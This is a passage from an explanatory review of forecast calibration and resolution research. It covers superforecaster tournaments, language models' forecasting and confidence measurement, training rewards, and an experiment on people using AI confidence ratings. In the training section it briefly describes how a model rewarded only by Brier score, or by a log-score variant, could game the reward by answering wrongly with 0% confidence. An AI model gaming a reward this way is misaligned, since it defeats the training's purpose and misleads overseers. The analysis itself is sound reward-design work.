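| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

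Training clearly improved resolution in both years (p < .001). Its effect on calibration was borderline (p = .04 in the first year and about .05 in the second). Teaming also clearly improved resolution in both years, and calibration in the second year. These results suggest that training can raise resolution too, not just better information. Advice to look up how often similar events have happened could improve both calibration and resolution, because it gives people a more sensible starting point for each question.

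Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years of the project. They measured a person's confidence in each forecast by the highest probability the person gave to any outcome. Their results therefore measure something closer to confidence in one's own answer than most forecasting records do.

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
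|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered forecasters' confidence, and working in a team mainly raised their accuracy. But comparing average confidence with average accuracy measures only calibration-in-the-large, so it can't detect the effect of training on resolution that Mellers and colleagues found.

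Accuracy generally rose with confidence in these data, except at the top of the scale. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts at 100%, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Many of these failures came from people who forecast 100% soon after a question opened and didn't update. Mellers and colleagues report that 100% forecasts made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Anyone who checked the least confident forecasts first would have reached the 100% group last, even though a larger share of its forecasts were wrong than at 95%.

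The volunteers also used a five-point scale to rate their expertise on each question or, in the third year, their confidence in the forecast. Moore and colleagues found no strong relation between these ratings and accuracy, even though the same people's probabilities were informative. Years of practice didn't improve calibration. People in their third year had about the same calibration curves as people in their first.

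### Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' accuracy largely to their resolution, which was higher than any other group's. Superforecasters were also better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams. The statistical evidence was stronger for this difference than for the one in resolution, but that doesn't make the difference larger, and there was less to gain from calibration because ordinary forecasters were already well calibrated. Some of the calibration advantage may come from sample size. Superforecasters answered 95 questions each on average, against 61 for members of ordinary teams, and small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Small samples also make resolution look higher than it is, so sample size can't explain the superforecasters' higher resolution.

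*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If their first-year success had been just luck, their scores would have fallen back towards the average.

It is harder to say how much superforecasters gained from working together, because the researchers chose them for their past performance and left no equally good group in ordinary teams for comparison. Superforecasters also put in much more effort, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their record therefore combines the effects of talent, teamwork and effort. The effects of training and teaming are much easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned people to those conditions. Mellers and colleagues found that both effects remained after they accounted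 for how early and how often people made predictions.

### Noise

One person may sort events better than another because they know more, or because they use the same knowledge more consistently. A resolution figure doesn't distinguish between these causes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to separate them in *Bias, Information, Noise*, using the tournament data.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between information, noise and bias in forecasts. A forecaster must state the probability that both tosses land heads. If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss, the right forecast is 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, so the forecasts vary because the forecaster has information. If the forecaster instead mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, the forecasts still vary between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated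 to the outcome. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as forecasts that are too high because the forecaster thinks the coin favours heads.

In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it, Z\*, is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is Z₀. Both follow bell curves, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = mean of Z₀ − mean of Z\*

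information = covariance of Z₀ and Z\*

noise = variance of Z₀ − covariance of Z₀ and Z\*

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster has every relevant signal. In the model, forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they state the probability that would be correct if they had neither, Φ(Z₀/√(1 − information)).

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question's outcome. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so bias here means a tendency to expect too much or too little change. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each component removed. Because each component's effect depends on the other two, the researchers averaged over every order in which the three could change.

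| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teaming, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction was the largest component in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and had previously described superforecasters as people who pick up subtle clues that others miss. The new analysis suggested that superforecasters' accuracy came more from discipline than from reading the news unusually well.

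This account is compatible with the finding that superforecasters excelled in resolution, because noise worsens both of Murphy's terms, reliability and resolution. Suppose a forecaster correctly sorts 1,000 events into 500 with an 80% chance and 500 with a 20% chance. Reliability is 0, resolution is 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead mislabels a random quarter of each group, only 65% of the events labelled 80% happen, and 35% of those labelled 20% do.

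| | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.16 |
| With noise | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.25 |

The noisy forecasts are overconfident, although the forecaster has no tendency to exaggerate. They are also much worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Recalibrating them to 65% and 35% would remove the reliability term but leave resolution at a quarter of its noise-free value. Removing the noise would restore both calibration and resolution.

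The two analyses also use "bias" and "calibration" for different things. In their model, Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Their finding that training reduced noise but barely changed bias is therefore consistent with the finding by Moore and colleagues that training reduced overconfidence.

Satopää and colleagues estimated that superforecasters had more information than trained teams (0.60 against 0.44) and less noise (0.28 against 0.65). The direction of these differences is more certain than how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from each. The noise component includes any variation that the model can't connect to the outcome, so it might include systematic errors that the researchers failed to model. They acknowledge this risk, but found that their method recovered the right values in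 simulated data, including some simulations that broke its assumptions.

### Rounding probabilities to words

Good forecasts can also lose accuracy when they are communicated. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and uses 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to estimate how much accuracy such vagueness loses.

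They divided the probability scale into grades and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its grade. Two grades correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

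| Forecasters | Seven equal grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

When forecasters are limited to seven phrases, untrained people lose almost no accuracy, while superforecasters lose the most because their forecasts contain more distinctions that turn out to be real.

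The largest percentages need some care, since superforecasters' scores were so low that even a small increase is a large percentage. Using midpoints also creates miscalibration. With two grades, a forecast of 98% becomes 75%, and if the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625. A reader with a record of past forecasts could correct for the miscalibration, but couldn't recover the distinction between 60% and 98%. Friedman and colleagues' findings held when they replaced forecasts with the average forecast in each grade instead of the midpoint. They didn't test what would happen if forecasters used words from the start, because everyone in the tournament stated numbers.

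Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities to a seven-grade scale slightly improved the median score, which fits the evidence that people are too ready to state 0% or 100%. For less extreme probabilities, precision helped on average. Training and teamwork predicted who would benefit from precision, but education and skill with numbers did not.

These calculations assume that the reader knows which range each phrase stands for. In a follow-up to the Canadian study, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts. But accuracy fell substantially when readers had to interpret the words themselves. Readers of the Canadian unit's finished reports had to do this because the reports omitted the numbers.

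### What tournaments leave out

Tournament organisers choose questions they can score. IARPA wanted questions with clear outcomes, usually within a year, and rejected events that seemed to have less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. This selection makes the volunteers' good calibration more impressive, but the results provide little evidence about rare events, such as the outbreak of a major war, or about distant ones. Volunteers could also choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question when comparing accuracy.

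A prize for finishing first can also change forecasts, because someone who wants to win may take risks that worsen their expected Brier score. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this happened among superforecasters in the last ten days of a question, when the probabilities they gave to change became too low. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly when nothing happens, but worsens it much more in the rare case when something does.

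Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score also treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. A forecaster whose only mistake was failing to foresee a world war might win a tournament, but people would not admire that record.

Most importantly for overseers, the tournaments scored forecasts, not the decisions of people who read them. Ministers who ignore a superforecaster's 80% gain nothing from it, and those who treat every probability above 50% as a "yes" gain less than its Brier score suggests. Measuring how much value is lost this way requires experiments in which people see someone else's probability and then make a decision.

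## Measurements of language models' confidence

Language models now take part in forecasting tournaments, so researchers can compare their forecasts directly with people's. Other research, mostly on exam-style questions, measures whether a model's confidence is lower when its own answer is wrong. A model that does well in tournaments may not do well on that measure.

### Event forecasts in 2026

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.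 Cassi's system breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

The comparison of Cassi's system with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the comparisons for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore show no clear difference, but they don't rule one out. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and it relies on a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time.

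Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's experiments had shown that teams do better. The reply also raises the problem of models copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Copying a price can earn a good score, but it gives no new information to a reader who can already see the market.

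The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running its FutureEval contest with people and bots in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten beat every bot. Selecting the bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

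*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. It also reports that, in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. It adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

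These comparisons use total scores, so they don't show whether AI systems match people through calibration, resolution or a different mixture of the two.

### Reliability and resolution in models' forecasts

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. The table covers questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. The base rate's score is the uncertainty term in Murphy's identity, so the last column equals resolution minus reliability, apart from small binning errors.

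| Model | Brier score | Score of the base rate | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

The smallest model lost more from miscalibration than it gained from sorting. The Claude models did only slightly better than the base rate. The newer versions were no better than the older ones, even though Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026 and so may have contained some of the outcomes.

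Li and colleagues publish the separate Murphy terms for only one model, which they call "Opus" without giving the version, so their data can't show whether models differ more in reliability or in resolution. The data do show how that model's forecasts differed between older events, which it could have learned about in training, and newer ones.

| Term | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
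|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score was better on the newer events, although the model was worse at distinguishing those that would happen from those that wouldn't. Resolution fell from 21% of uncertainty to 16%, but calibration improved and the newer questions had a base rate further from 50%. Perfect recalibration would lower the score on the newer events only to 0.181, so the model mostly lacked resolution.

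The four Claude models also tended to do badly on the same newer events. The correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.75 on these events, compared with 0.53 on the older ones. A second Claude model would therefore be a poor check on the first, at least when neither can look anything up.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports Murphy terms for five simulated AI forecasters, whose model names are placeholders. The forecasters differ more in resolution (0.048 to 0.065) than in reliability (0.005 to 0.012), but this follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence about real models.

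The paper's calculation of how many questions a comparison needs is more useful. Suppose two forecasters give an event the probabilities p and b, and its true probability is q. The variance of the difference between their squared errors is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

If q is 50% and forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, about 350 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in the Brier score, and about 1,400 give the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. The results for the Claude models fit this estimate. On about 1,500 shared questions, the 0.009 gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 was statistically significant, and the smaller gaps that Li and colleagues tested were not.

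Calibration was a larger problem than resolution in a test with biological evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. Half the hypotheses were true, and answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol had an AUC of 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 had 0.752, so both were much better than chance at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25.

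Like the imaginary model C, both models separate true hypotheses from false ones well but are poorly calibrated. Their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but giving too low a probability to true and false hypotheses alike is different from the Canadian analysts' caution. The two models discriminate about equally well, and miscalibration accounts for most of both models' loss.

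The two studies may disagree about the main weakness because the biological cases came with relevant evidence, whereas the market questions came without supporting evidence and gave the models little to distinguish one event from another.

### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

Measurements of a model's confidence that its own answer is right depend on how researchers extract that confidence. They commonly use three methods.

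- **Stated confidence.** The model gives a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". In the set-up that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, a model writes out its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, so the figure can depend on everything before it.
- **Token probabilities.** A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of each option. For longer answers, they can ask the model whether its answer is right and use the probability it gives to "yes".
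- **Agreement across samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and researchers group the answers by meaning. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%.

These methods can give different results for the same model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared them across five models and found that token probabilities and agreement in meaning discriminated better than the wording of the answers on every dataset. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also improved the wording by rewriting answers to reflect a recalibrated signal, and the correlation between signal and phrasing was above 0.9. The next section covers how people interpret such phrases.

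*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) tested how well two models' confidence picked out translation errors in five language pairs. A measure based on token probabilities had the lowest ECE for both models. But stated confidence detected errors better than the token-based measures in five of the ten combinations of model and language pair, and the token-based measures never clearly beat every version of stated confidence. The method with the lowest ECE was therefore often worse than stated confidence at finding errors. Stated confidence was better calibrated when the models chose from a scale of phrases than when they gave a number.

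Results also depend on how a model is asked about its confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a study of 33 frontier models, found that how a model behaved when asked to keep or withdraw an answer didn't predict how well its stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A finding that a model "doesn't know when it is wrong" therefore applies only to the method and task that produced it.

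### Discrimination and calibration on question answering

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 and finds that AUC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. On some deception tasks, AUC is close to chance, as a later section describes.

Suppose an overseer wants to catch 90% of a model's wrong answers by checking every answer below some level of confidence. Under the bell-curve model that Li and Steyvers use, such figures mean that the overseer will also have to check many right answers.

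| AUC | Share of right answers they must check |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 15% |

A model that withheld its doubtful answers would face the same trade-off, because it would withhold many right answers too. The review estimates that it would withhold less than 5% of its right answers only if AUC were at least 0.95, far above the AUC of any method reported for questions that depend on knowledge. In the bell-curve model, withholding 5% of the right answers at that AUC would remove about 75% of the wrong ones.

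Discrimination varies a great deal from model to model. Li and Steyvers measured it in 102 variants of open language models, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, the correlation between AUC and accuracy was 0.84, so accuracy explained about 70% of the variation in AUC. More accurate models usually discriminated better, but three Llama variants had low accuracy and high AUC. All these models are several generations old, and many of the variants are the same model with a different prompt, so the exact correlation may not hold for current systems.

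*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Even a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.30 if it always states 100% confidence, which is worse than the 0.19 scored by guessing among four options and stating 25%. *ConfidenceBench* describes the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on discrimination and accuracy. Differences in those could therefore explain the paper's finding that newer models are not always better calibrated.

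Poor calibration and good discrimination occur together in recent open models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but their expected calibration error was high because the probabilities were consistently too extreme. Ghosh and colleagues' small models were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, which recalibration can't fix.

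Across the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on applied professional knowledge and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. An overseer who used one confidence threshold for every subject would get less help from it on mathematics than on business law, for example. The result comes from one benchmark, MMLU, and one way of asking for confidence.

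### What training changes

Post-hoc recalibration can turn model C into model B, but not model A into model B. Training with a proper score can in principle do both, because the score improves whenever calibration error falls or resolution rises.

A reward based only on the Brier score would be dangerous for a model that chooses its own answers. It could earn a perfect score by always answering wrongly and stating 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani, Puri and colleagues, avoids this by also rewarding right answers. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

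y − (c − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which makes the expected reward p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward doesn't favor a less likely one. The usual reward for reasoning models is y alone. Its expected value is p whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence.

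For the three imaginary models, the average reward (accuracy minus the Brier score) is 0.64 for A, 0.6925 for B and 0.6726 for C. B's reward is higher than A's by 0.0525, which is exactly B's resolution, and higher than C's by 0.0199, which is C's reliability term. The reward therefore increases with both better calibration and better resolution.

Some proper scores would not work in this formula. With the logarithmic score, an honest model would have an expected reward of −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong, so it would earn more by giving the wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

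Igoe and colleagues measured how well this kind of training works for event forecasts. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 32,000 biological hypotheses in each of three fields. The models couldn't choose the hypotheses, so the reward needed no term for right answers. One version, which outputs a number directly instead of text, reached an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177, better than both frontier models. The versions that wrote their probabilities as text were better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.032 against 0.066.

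Two remedies that require fewer resources than training were less effective. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse. Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of the trained models but left AUC unchanged. It also requires known outcomes, which Igoe and colleagues count as a drawback, though their own training requires far more of them.

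A reward can't give a model knowledge it lacks. When the researchers trained on two fields and tested on the third, calibration carried over but discrimination did not. They acknowledge that even the calibration result may be too favourable, because half the hypotheses in every field were true. A model that had learned to keep its average confidence near 50% would look well calibrated in the new field too.

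Training also changed how strongly the models reacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning first, its changes were about eight times too large before training and close to correct afterward. The version with the best Brier score still made changes more than twice as large as justified, so an overseer can't use the Brier score to judge whether a model's confidence moves by the right amount as evidence comes in.

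The trained model gave better probabilities, but when asked directly which experiment to look at next, it did no better than the other models. It did better only when a separate procedure used its probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 for any model asked directly. The researchers measured information by the change in one of their own trained models' probabilities, which may favour their method. Judged by how quickly belief in the right conclusion rose, the method was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5.

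### What pooled figures hide

A benchmark's AUC also compares answers from different tasks. If the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, a model can get a high AUC just by stating lower confidence on the hard ones.

Suppose two models, G and H, each correctly answer 450 of 500 easy questions and 250 of 500 hard ones. G states 90% confidence for every easy question and 50% for every hard one. H uses the same two confidence levels for both sets of questions. In each set, it gives the higher level to 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

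| | AUC on easy questions | AUC on hard questions | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Model H | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

G is perfectly calibrated and has the higher pooled AUC, although it can't identify any errors within either task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse rankings in this way, so it doesn't use pooled AUC as a main result. G's pooled AUC of 0.74 would also look respectable, since the usual range is 0.70 to 0.85.

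*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two sources of a pooled AUC:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. For model G, λ is 0.40 and the AUC is 0.5 within tasks and 0.9 between tasks, which gives an overall AUC of 0.74.

Each group in that paper consists of repeated attempts at the same problem. Any measure that depends only on the problem, such as its difficulty, has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within groups. Most benchmarks record one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the pooled AUC doesn't measure how well confidence distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

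Studies that record several attempts at each question show a large difference between how well confidence ranks answers to different questions and how well it ranks answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined a measure based on token scores. Its AUC was 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions but 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. The AUC for all pairs together was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

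*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUC of 0.945. Predictors given information from the run had pooled AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75 but within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.54, so they barely distinguished runs that would fail from runs that would succeed at the same task.

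The figure an overseer needs depends on what they are choosing between. An overseer with one answer to each of 1,000 different questions wants to know which questions the model gets wrong, so differences in confidence between questions are useful unless the overseer already knows which ones are hard. If the overseer is choosing among five attempts at the same piece of code, the model's confidence needs to distinguish good attempts from bad ones within that problem. A model can have a pooled AUC of 0.80 and still show almost no ability to do this.

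Developers who have several attempts at each problem can measure this directly. For those with only one attempt per problem, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* recommends testing how much a measure adds to a prediction based on the question alone.

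## Experiments that vary how well confidence separates right answers from wrong

In theory, an overseer who knows a model's record gains more from its confidence as AUC rises, but real overseers might ignore or misread it. To test this, Li and Steyvers gave people AI assistants whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to different degrees, and measured how often the people's final answers were correct.

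### Judging dots with an AI assistant

Li and Steyvers recruited 110 adults in the United States through an online panel. On each of 100 trials, a participant watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. The participant picked a colour and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the assistant's pick and its confidence, and could change their answer. They saw the correct answer at the end of every trial.

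The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five assistants. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in their intended AUC. The fifth was right 55% of the time, about as often as unaided people in pilot studies, but had an AUC of 0.99. The last column of the table applies the formula for joint accuracy to each group's own accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula's prediction |
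|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 66% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 66% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 66% | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Among the four equally accurate assistants, people did better as AUC rose (p < .001). Higher AUC also increased the margin by which people beat their own unaided accuracy or the AI's, whichever was higher. In the fitted trend, that margin was about 10 percentage points higher at an AUC of 0.99 than at 0.50.

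As predicted, people working with the fifth assistant did significantly better than people working with any of the first three, even though those three assistants were right 11 points more often. The formula predicts a lead of 3 points over the group whose assistant had an AUC of 0.89, and the actual lead was 5.

### Why people fell short of the ideal

The largest shortfall was 4 points, in the group whose assistant had 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. Accepting every answer from that assistant would have given 0.66, and ideal use of its confidence would have given 0.82, so people got about three-quarters of the possible gain. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, so its average has a standard error of one to two points. The 4-point shortfall is just under two standard errors, and some of it may be chance.

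The first group's result of 0.67 is slightly above the prediction, which uses the group's average accuracy even though members varied a good deal. Roughly one in five was probably right more than 66% of the time alone, and the best strategy for those people was to ignore the assistant. Allowing for them raises the group's ideal result to about 0.67, so the actual result doesn't mean that people found information in useless confidence figures.

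Li and Steyvers note that people are not ideal observers, but the experiment doesn't show where participants went wrong. They may have needed time to learn what the confidence figures meant, whereas the formula describes someone who knows from the start. Someone who accepted every answer for 25 trials and then chose perfectly would average 0.78, the observed figure. But with the same slow start, the fifth group would have averaged only about 0.72, and it averaged 0.78.

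People may also have stuck to their first answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people who judged first were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. Participants who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than those who were making a mistake.

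The dot task also asked people for their own judgement first. If their errors and the AI's were unrelated, the AI was right and the person wrong on about 31% of trials in the fourth group and 24% in the fifth. Refusing one in ten of those corrections would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points in the fourth group and 2 in the fifth. Reluctance to accept corrections could account for most of the fourth group's shortfall, but it doesn't explain the fifth group's success. The groups were so small that the difference between them may be due to chance.

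### Calibration was not a controlled variable

The comparison isolates the effect of discrimination only if all the assistants were equally well calibrated. Li and Steyvers don't report the assistants' calibration or the means and spread of their confidence.

In the bell-curve model, calibration can stay perfect while AUC changes, but only if the spread of the confidence figures changes to match. By the formula behind the switch-point, stated and true log-odds are equal at every level of confidence only if (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² is 1, which means σ = d, and the midpoint (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 is logit θ. For a calibrated assistant with 66% accuracy, these conditions fix the median confidence figures at each AUC.

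| AUC | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.76 | 76% | 54% |
| 0.89 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 0.9% |

If the spread stayed the same instead, calibration would change. Suppose σ is 1 for every assistant and the midpoint stays at logit θ. The assistant with an AUC of 0.76 is then almost perfectly calibrated. The assistant with an AUC of 0.99 is right 95% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and 18% of the time when it states 50%.

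So the groups saw either different calibration or much more extreme numbers, and either could have affected how people responded. This weakens comparisons between neighbouring conditions. For example, part of the rise from 0.69 to 0.73 might have come from figures that were easier to interpret.

Calibration can't explain the whole effect. Even with perfect calibration, people using the second assistant could have reached at most about 0.71, unless they also knew which of their own judgements to doubt. The first group's result suggests that knowing this added little. People with the fourth assistant reached 0.78, so its better discrimination must have contributed. How much each step in AUC contributes by itself remains uncertain.

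### An AUC of 0.99 with four options

Li and Steyvers call the fifth assistant a realistic inversion scenario because 55% accuracy is typical of unaided people, but its AUC is not realistic for this task. An AI that picks the most likely of four colours must be right at least 25% of the time at every level of confidence, because if its evidence made the chosen colour less likely than that, another colour would be more likely.

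This limits AUC, which is highest when an AI is certain on some trials and guesses on the rest. To be right 66% of the time, such an AI must be certain on 55% of trials and get a quarter of its guesses right, which gives an AUC of 0.91. At 55% accuracy, the limit is 0.86. An AUC of 0.99 requires an AI that often has strong evidence against its own answer and gives it anyway.

This limit affects how large the inversion can be in practice. The best possible 55% AI would be certain on 40% of trials and guess on the other 60%. A person who is right 57% of the time and uses their own judgement whenever the AI guesses would reach 74% accuracy. That is higher than the 71% predicted for the 66% assistant with an AUC of 0.76, but lower than the 75% predicted for the one with an AUC of 0.89.

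Open-ended questions don't have this limit, but measured AUCs are still far below 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites an average AUC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task for a method that groups sampled answers by meaning. At that AUC, the formula predicts that a person who is right 55% of the time would reach 72% accuracy with an AI that is right 66% of the time, compared with 66% at an AUC of 0.50. In the experiment, the condition with the nearest AUC, 0.76, raised final accuracy by 2 percentage points over the assistant whose confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

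### Feedback and independent errors

Participants could learn each assistant's record because they saw the right answer after every trial. An overseer who finds out whether an answer was right only by checking it learns much more slowly, and learns little about the high-confidence answers they don't check. The experiment therefore shows what people can do with informative confidence ratings after practice, but not what they do with the ratings of a model that is new to them.

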